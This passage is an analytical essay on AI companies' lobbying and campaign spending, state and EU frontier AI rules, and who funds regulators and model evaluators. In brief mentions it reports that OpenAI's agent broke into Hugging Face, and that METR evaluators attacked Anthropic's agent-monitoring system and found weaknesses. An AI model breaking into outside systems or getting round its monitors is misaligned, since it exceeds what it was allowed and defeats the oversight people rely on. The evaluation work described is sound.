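Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists do this to help those legislators, not to change votes. Legislators have too little time and too few staff, so lobbyists supply research, draft text and political intelligence to the ones whose goals they share. On this account, lobbying hardly changes votes, but a friendly legislator does more work on the lobbyist's issue. A cause with no lobbyists can lose even when most officials support it, because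 nobody has time to write the amendment.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi used American lobbying reports to study whether clients pay for expertise or contacts. They counted lobbyists as connected to legislators whose campaigns they had donated to. When a legislator moved to a committee with a different subject, connected lobbyists tended to change subject too, whereas an expert in health policy, for example, would have stayed with it. Lobbyists with connections also earned more, while expertise brought little extra pay. If access matters most, a company's influence should depend on who holds office and fall when its contacts leave.

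A single dinner can involve all three, so the accounts are easier to tell apart by what happens afterwards, such as whether a politician who took a donation and then voted against the donor's wishes gets another one.

### How far influence moves the standard

In the running example, a regulator with capture weight λ sets the standard at *s* = (10 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). This is the average of the best level for society, 10, and the developer's own choice, 2, with weights 1 and λ. One more unit of safety effort changes social welfare by 10 − *s* and the developer's profit by 2 − *s*. At the regulator's standard, the first effect plus λ times the second is zero.

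| Capture weight λ | Standard | Developer's balance | Benefit to others | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −30 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | −6 | 48 | 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

When λ rises from 0 to 1, the developer gains 24 and other people lose 32, a net loss to society of 8. When it rises from 1 to 3, the developer gains only 6 more and society loses another 10. The first concessions benefit the developer most and do the least damage. Starting from a standard of 10, where social welfare peaks, a small cut saves the developer about 8 per unit of effort and barely reduces welfare. An official can therefore grant several small concessions in good conscience and end up with a weak rule.

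Grossman and Helpman's *a* is the reciprocal of λ. If *a* is 1, the developer must pay the regulator at least 8 to get a standard of 6, to make up for the welfare the regulator gives up, and the concession is worth 24. If *a* is 50, in line with the tariff estimates, λ is 0.02 and the standard falls only to about 9.8. Tariffs differ from safety rules, but if that figure is even close to right for safety rules, payments to the regulator would hardly weaken a standard.

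Lobbyists' information and labor can weaken the rule much more, even when λ is 0. A regulator that believes the developer's low estimate of the harm to others will set the rule at 6 in good faith. An office that wants ten provisions will also set it at 6 if it has the staff to write only six and no lobbyist will help with the other four.

Lobbying by the other side raises the standard. If the regulator also gives extra weight μ to the benefit outsiders get, the standard becomes (10 + 2λ + 8μ)/(1 + λ). It returns to 10 when λ and μ are both 1, and is 8 when λ is 1 and μ is 0.5. The opposing lobby offsets the first in this way only if it wants what outsiders want, which is open to question when another developer pays for it.

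### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. These figures come from a Financial Times report, as summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent the most, about $13 million. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and nearly $6 million in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

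In the third quarter, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those differences are a good reason not to compare Nvidia closely with the other two, but they should not change the sum. The larger total may include fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

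These are small sums for companies of this size, and they cover every subject a company lobbies on. In the third quarter, OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic listed export controls, AI provisions in a child safety bill, and Trump's order renaming AI. American law requires companies to disclose the subjects they lobbied on and the offices they contacted, but not what they asked for, so the disclosures don't show whether a company spent money supporting or opposing a safety standard.

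Some AI companies favor more oversight, according to POGO, and Fortune (2026) found Anthropic and OpenAI backing opposing bills in Illinois. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action therefore went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says more plausibly that the lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

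The growth in lobbying spending is weak evidence that lobbying works. Much of it came after the government suspended Anthropic's models in June and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July. Companies lobby more when rules look likely, so heavy lobbying can coincide with strict new rules even if the lobbying weakened them.

Lobbying sometimes fails. Many technology companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the House passed one in May 2025. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise on the ban but withdrew from it within a day, after which the ban failed.

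### Campaign money and the midterms

The companies and their investors spent far more on elections. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which favors limits on political money, counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. Most of this goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The total includes Anthropic's money, so it does not measure opposition to regulation.

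The two largest AI networks had opposing goals. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and Public First's spending is self-reported.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Binding rules for frontier developers |
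| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings give lower totals, which cover only reported payments for or against particular candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from the industry's side by 6 November and $44.4 million from pro-safety and populist groups, some of which Public First does not run. By both counts, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

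Many of Leading the Future's 41 wins were in safe seats, so the total is less impressive than it looks. Gage finds that the group lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, while Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) counts only one such race. The group's largest loss was in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate.

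Public First did better, but probably not because of its money. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Two populist groups targeted ten candidates between them, nearly all Republicans, and all ten lost. Counting each group's targets separately gives 11, because both targeted Jon Husted of Ohio. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the national swing to Democrats.

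The most direct attack on a regulator of AI came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, when Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who had written New York's frontier AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, but he lost. One race proves little about the effect of money, especially when the bigger spender lost, but other legislators could still read the result as a warning. Leading the Future also lost support over the race. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

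Donors who want goodwill have reason to back candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes this as a deliberate strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, that buys or rewards loyalty and also makes the donors' record look better. But the loyalty is unreliable. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out for state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Any bargain of the kind Grossman and Helpman describe was therefore not enforced.

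Goodwill may matter more in blocking a bill. A bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, so a company has many chances to delay or weaken it. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election. Hashim nevertheless expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than before and thinks strong legislation is now much more likely. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good, so a legislator would risk more by ignoring them than by losing a donor.

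### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July, Anthropic requested changes in a letter. An Assembly committee rewrote the bill in August.

| Before August 2024 | After | Who had asked |
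|---|---|---|
| The state could seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, though a court could still order a developer to stop | Anthropic |
| A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | No new agency, and a small board with some of its tasks | Anthropic |
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Public statements with no criminal penalty | Start-up investors and other critics |
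| "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm | "Reasonable care" | Several developers and critics |

The amendments closely match Anthropic's letter, and Wiener openly credited the company's suggestions. Anthropic's chief executive then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This looks like the process Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a company helps a legislator it partly agrees with to write the text. But the appropriations committee made the cuts. Its job is to limit spending, and California had a large budget deficit that year, so it might have dropped the new agency even without the letter. The deficit does not explain the switch to penalties after harm, because that change saved the state little.

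OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it as an independent expert, though she ran a start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a rule based on a model's size would miss smaller models that are just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding month, which suggests that the industry did not control his decisions, though none of those bills would have cost frontier developers as much.

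Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it has no general duty to take care against catastrophic harm and no shutdown requirement. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's training cost for a first violation, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for any model it covered. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

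Anthropic endorsed the final version of California's SB 53. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules, and SB 53 does let the state accept a federal reporting rule instead of its own. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz worked to weaken the law. The loss of the audits is hard to tie to any one company.

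The veto accounts for most of the difference between the two bills, and the running example shows why it is a good target for lobbying. Suppose legislators want a standard of 10 and the governor has a capture weight of 3. The governor's favorite standard is 4, but without a law the developer will choose 2. The governor likes 6 and 2 equally, and so will veto anything above 6. Knowing this, legislators pass 6, and society ends up with 42 instead of 50, even though nobody has influenced any legislator. A governor with a capture weight of 1 would accept anything up to 10, so a little influence over a veto may change nothing.

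The same limit applies if the governor sincerely believed that a safety duty would drive companies out of the state.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act almost unanimously in June 2025. As Andrews reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm.

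Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to propose changes to the RAISE Act. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that she wanted to replace the whole text with the wording of SB 53, with minimal changes. Legislators had ten days to negotiate.

| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
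| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Safety plan before release | Required | Not required | Not required |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes |

The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and IAPP notes that developers' plans must explain how they will handle various risks. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the result as California's law, SB 53, with some additions. SB 53 was stricter on one point because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the legislature's bill required 100 or more.

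The industry had asked for something very similar. A representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry association, had said the group wanted the RAISE Act to be closer to California's law. The American Prospect reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Leading the Future had pledged $100 million against candidates who favored regulation, and Hochul was up for reelection in 2026. In an interview with Fox News, Bores blamed "AI oligarchs" who he said were trying to buy statehouses.

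The rewrite of New York's RAISE Act to match California's law looks more like a bought favor than any other American case, but there are good reasons to copy California regardless of lobbying. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC told Fox News that matching laws would create a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal one. Many people with no stake in the industry dislike a patchwork of state laws, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that almost everyone involved, including the bill's sponsors, would have preferred a federal rule. Copying a finished text also saves work. Trump's executive order against state AI laws cannot have prompted the rewrite, because it came two days later, though a draft of the order had been public since November.

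The goal of a national standard explains why Hochul wanted the same duties as California, but not why the fines should fall from $30 million to $1 million. Different fines would not have made companies follow two sets of rules. The cut in fines and the removal of the release ban are therefore the changes most likely to reflect industry influence. Legislators reversed only a little of the cut and did not restore the release ban.

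New York's procedure also helped the industry. Hochul could rewrite a finished bill and threaten a veto if legislators refused her changes, while Newsom could only accept or reject one. In the running example, a governor with a capture weight of 3 who can only veto will accept a standard of 6, but one who can also make a final offer can push it toward 4. Lobbyists had months after the vote to concentrate on Hochul's office.

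### The EU code of practice and the delay

The EU's AI Act leaves the details of frontier developers' duties to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with nearly a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

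In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had much less chance to speak. But the drafters were following the AI Act, which invites providers to help draw up the code and gives civil society and academics only a supporting role. Any regulatory capture would therefore have happened when the legislature wrote that article.

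The change that drew the most protest was in the third draft. The second draft had required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third moved it to a list of risks to consider. Companies including Google and Meta had argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. The drafters also had a legal reason, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and weaker models can discriminate too.

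The drafters largely kept the requirements for outside testing, which developers had also attacked. The final code requires independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a developer can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Trump administration had also lobbied against the code, and how much of that was industry influence depends on whether the companies had asked for it.

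In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The European Commission immediately refused. In November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed postponing the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to a delay.

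The companies got most of what they had asked for, four months after the Commission publicly refused. The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which was true. But industry also helped write those standards. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the committee writing them worked for companies or consultancies. No evidence shows that these members delayed the standards on purpose. Several governments had also not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules, and by then the Commission had made competitiveness a priority.

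None of this postponed the duties of frontier developers. The delay is a success for companies that use AI in products or services, but it is little evidence about frontier safety rules.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that officials in many countries have come to believe safety rules will make them lose a race for AI, usually against China. This could explain all of these cases, because an official with that belief will weaken a rule even without lobbying. In the running example, the official has a capture weight of 0 but subtracts the loss from falling behind from the benefit of safety effort. Abiri thinks the belief is wrong, partly because leads in AI last only months, and that it survives because it suits companies. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If officials got the belief from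 submissions like that one, lobbying did change the rule, through the information it gave them.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

OpenAI's warning was a public comment, one of the few kinds of lobbying that anyone can read. When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to publish the proposal, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. Agencies also ask for comments on broader questions, as the White House did for its AI plan in 2025.

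Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped short comments and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find every source each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business |
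|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

In their comments, businesses cited mostly websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than companies did, perhaps because companies leave the legal argument to them. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses did this no more often than other groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent when universities cited theirs.

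Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence behind it is limited. Citations are only one kind of evidence, and a developer describing how its own model behaved in a test may have nothing to cite, even though regulators lack this information most. The study also covers only proposals to which the government later responded, and it measures what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it.

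*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared the proposed and final versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with nearly 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. The effect was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. None of the rules were about AI, and agencies may have had good reasons to agree with businesses, such as practical problems that only a company would notice.

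Later work suggests the effect is smaller. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to a summary by Tran and colleagues. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, probably to protect the rule in court. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain.

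If businesses cite less evidence and still get more changes, something else probably persuades agencies. The agencies may value practical knowledge, fear a lawsuit, or have settled the matter in meetings before the comment period opened. The two findings come from different decades and different agencies, so this is a guess. A direct test would require both the comments and the agencies' meeting records.

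Public comments have so far had little effect on frontier safety rules in the United States, because the binding rules came from state legislatures. No agency published a docket for New York Governor Kathy Hochul's ten days of negotiation.

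## Who pays the regulator and the evaluators

A company that pays for its regulator, or for the outside experts who test its models, may get its way without lobbying, because the people checking it know where their income comes from. But someone has to pay them, and every possible payer has interests of its own.

### Six ways to pay

An assessor's independence depends on who can cut off the money, who picks the assessor, and whether the pay depends on the findings.

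| Source of money | Who can cut it | Who chooses the assessor | Does pay depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature, every year | The government | No |
| User fees | The legislature, and companies that can change regulator | The government | Not directly, but fees may come with deadlines |
| Compulsory levy into a pooled fund | The legislature | The fund's administrator | Not if the rules forbid it |
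| Payment by the company assessed | The company | The company | Indirectly, through repeat business |
| Philanthropy | The donors | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | No, but future access to models may |
| Insurers | The insurer, and clients who change insurer | The insurer | Through the insurer's own losses |

Real arrangements often mix these, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects several from other fields. American public companies pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit them, but each company still picks and pays its own auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can make a financial firm pay for a review by an outside expert, whom either the authority or the firm may appoint. Meta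 funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board will need more, and Meta is its only funder.

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have reason to pay for accurate assessments, but only of the losses they cover. In the running example, if the law makes the developer pay for half of the harm to outsiders, the developer and its insurer together want 6 units of effort, while the best level for society is 10. An assessor working for that insurer could measure the insured losses perfectly and have no reason to look at the other losses.

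Charging the industry saves taxpayers money. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a unit of tax costs society more than one unit. If that extra loss, the cost of public funds, is 0.3 per unit, testing that costs 4 costs society 5.2 when funded by taxes, but only 4 when funded by a fixed levy that developers cannot avoid. The saving of 1.2 is small compared with the damage a sympathetic regulator can do. If paying the levy raised the regulator's capture weight from 0 to about 0.24, the standard would fall from 10 to about 8.5, and the resulting loss would cancel the saving. A rise to 1 would cost society 8. A levy therefore needs rules that keep the payers away from the regulator's decisions, or a better justification than saving tax.

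### Drug companies and the FDA

The best-known American user fees are those that drug companies have paid to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. In exchange for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, and it now aims to decide most standard applications within ten months and urgent ones within six. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. These negotiations give the companies together a say in how quickly the agency's staff must work, although no single company can cut the agency's income.

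*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals began to bunch in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The first estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

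FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data had errors and that the agency's own records did not show the difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected some of the data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and a larger team again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 that, among the 222 new drugs and biological products the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved close to the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others.

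Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so a fast review is not dangerous in itself. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and take until the deadline to decide the difficult ones, in which case late approvals reflect difficult drugs and the deadline did no harm. The bunching of approvals just before the deadline counts against this as a full explanation, because a drug's difficulty does not depend on the calendar. If the deadline pushed some approvals forward, reviewers had less time for the drugs that needed it.

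None of this research compares an agency funded by fees with one funded by taxes under the same deadlines. The harm, if there is any, comes from the deadlines, and Congress could impose those on an agency it funds entirely from taxes. The bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would do this for AI by limiting the time for the National Security Agency's review. The fees matter because they gave the industry a reason and an opportunity to bargain over speed.

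Faster drug approval also has benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approval under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. The estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. It also has no close parallel in AI, where delaying a model deprives users of some convenience or productivity, but a bad release could hurt people who never used it.

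### Banks that can change supervisor

American banks can often choose their supervisor, because a bank can hold a national or a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, relies on fees from those banks for its funding, and state supervisors charge fees too. When a bank switches charter, its old supervisor loses those fees.

Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), asked whether supervisors go easier on banks that pay them more. Fees rise with a bank's assets, so Kisin and Manela used the abrupt changes between fee brackets in the charge for each additional dollar of assets to separate the effect of fees from the effect of size. Banks that paid more in fees got more lenient supervision, borrowed more and held riskier assets.

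The method works only if nothing else about supervision changes at the same bank sizes, and some other banking rules also use asset thresholds. Large banks also differ from small ones in other ways, such as how they raise money. The result is therefore only suggestive, though it fits some well-known cases. A US Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, had provided 12 to 15 percent of the income of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

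Another study of bank supervisors, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found no support for self-interest as the reason state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the difference had to come from the examiners rather than the banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. The study linked this to the greater weight state examiners gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their having fewer resources.

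An AI regulator funded by fees would be in a different position from either kind of bank supervisor. Developers could not take their fees to another federal agency if Congress gave the job to only one. But five or six companies would pay nearly all the fees, so each would matter as much to the regulator as Washington Mutual did to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The regulator could lose a large part of its budget if one of them failed, merged or moved its training abroad, so it might treat a struggling company gently.

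### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on paying assessors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own private audit firm. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some factories and not others, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

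The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random fifth or so of the measurements and took them again.
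- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers had independent staff repeat measurements at some of these plants too. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, which suggests that many of them made up readings that would pass.

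Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where a central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Average emissions at the plants with the new audits then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The audits achieved this moderate reduction without any change in the limits or the penalties. The regulator could already punish plants, most readily for extreme violations, and it now had better information about which ones to punish. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

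The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller improvement. The repeat measurements may account for much of the effect, since an auditor who knows that nobody will check has little reason to actually take the readings.

Some of this would carry over to AI. A developer that chooses its own auditor has the same hold over it as a factory owner in Surat has over his. But Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many competing audit firms, and particulates have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement. AI has a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a few hundred people worldwide who specialize in assessing their models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Two competent teams can also test the same model for dangerous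 abilities and honestly disagree, because one was better at drawing them out. A mismatch between an audit and a repeat test would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat.

### Public money for CAISI

Taxes fund the US government's testers. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in fiscal 2024. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending more than half that amount on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues.

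The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it would also have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency that does not regulate anyone, and let it license independent verification organizations (IVOs). CAISI could have written rules on these auditors' conflicts of interest and required them to disclose their funding. Bullock supports the money mainly because expertise takes years to build, and a government that waits for an emergency before hiring will have nobody who knows what to do. Bullock would therefore start building that expertise even under a commerce secretary who has shown little interest in AI safety.

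An authorization permits spending, but Congress decides separately each year how much an agency gets, and the amount is often lower than authorized. A developer that disliked CAISI's work could therefore ask a few members of the appropriations committees to cut its budget, without having to change the law. The White House can also propose cuts or leave posts empty. Tax funding keeps developers' money out of the regulator, but developers can still influence it through politicians, using all the methods they already use.

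A levy could protect CAISI from some of this. Five developers with $5 billion each in revenue, the threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, could cover $100 million by paying 0.4 percent of that revenue. The FDA cannot collect or spend its drug fees unless Congress allows it in each year's spending law, whereas the PCAOB sends its bills under a standing law and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The PCAOB's model would better protect CAISI from a lobbying campaign in the appropriations committees, but it would also make it harder for Congress to discipline an agency that had grown too close to the companies.

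### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test frontier models mostly remotely, by sending prompts to a version the developer made available. That tells them little about how a company uses its models internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at this kind of evaluation.

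In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

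Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, if the board did not resolve them, to the government.

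Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses have had inspectors on site for decades. In the United States, those inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be there. Nuclear operators pay nearly the whole budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission through fees, while taxes pay for meat inspection apart from overtime. The company cannot send any of these inspectors home. An embedded AI evaluator has no such protection, however it is funded. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an evaluator can look and warn but not stop anything.

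How evaluators are funded is also in dispute. Anthropic announced on 18 September that it would work with the consulting company Accenture, which is setting up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues list this among the evaluations that a developer commissions and pays for itself. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. American law bars a company's financial auditor from selling it certain other services. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule that would bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. The White House accord, which leaves each signatory to find its own external auditor, has no such rule.

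Critics of Anthropic make a different charge against METR. Sacks disputed the independence of the evaluators in Amodei's plan, and Hot Air described them as connected to Anthropic. The connection is through donors and careers. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both are also major donors to AI safety research. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that received grants from Moskovitz's foundation. Paul Christiano, the center's founder, was later one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, until 2024.

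The same history links METR at least as closely to OpenAI, where both Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked earlier (Hadfield and Clark 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). When people in a small field move between a few organizations, links like these will form to every developer. They are therefore poor evidence of loyalty to any one company, but people with similar careers and friends may still share blind spots.

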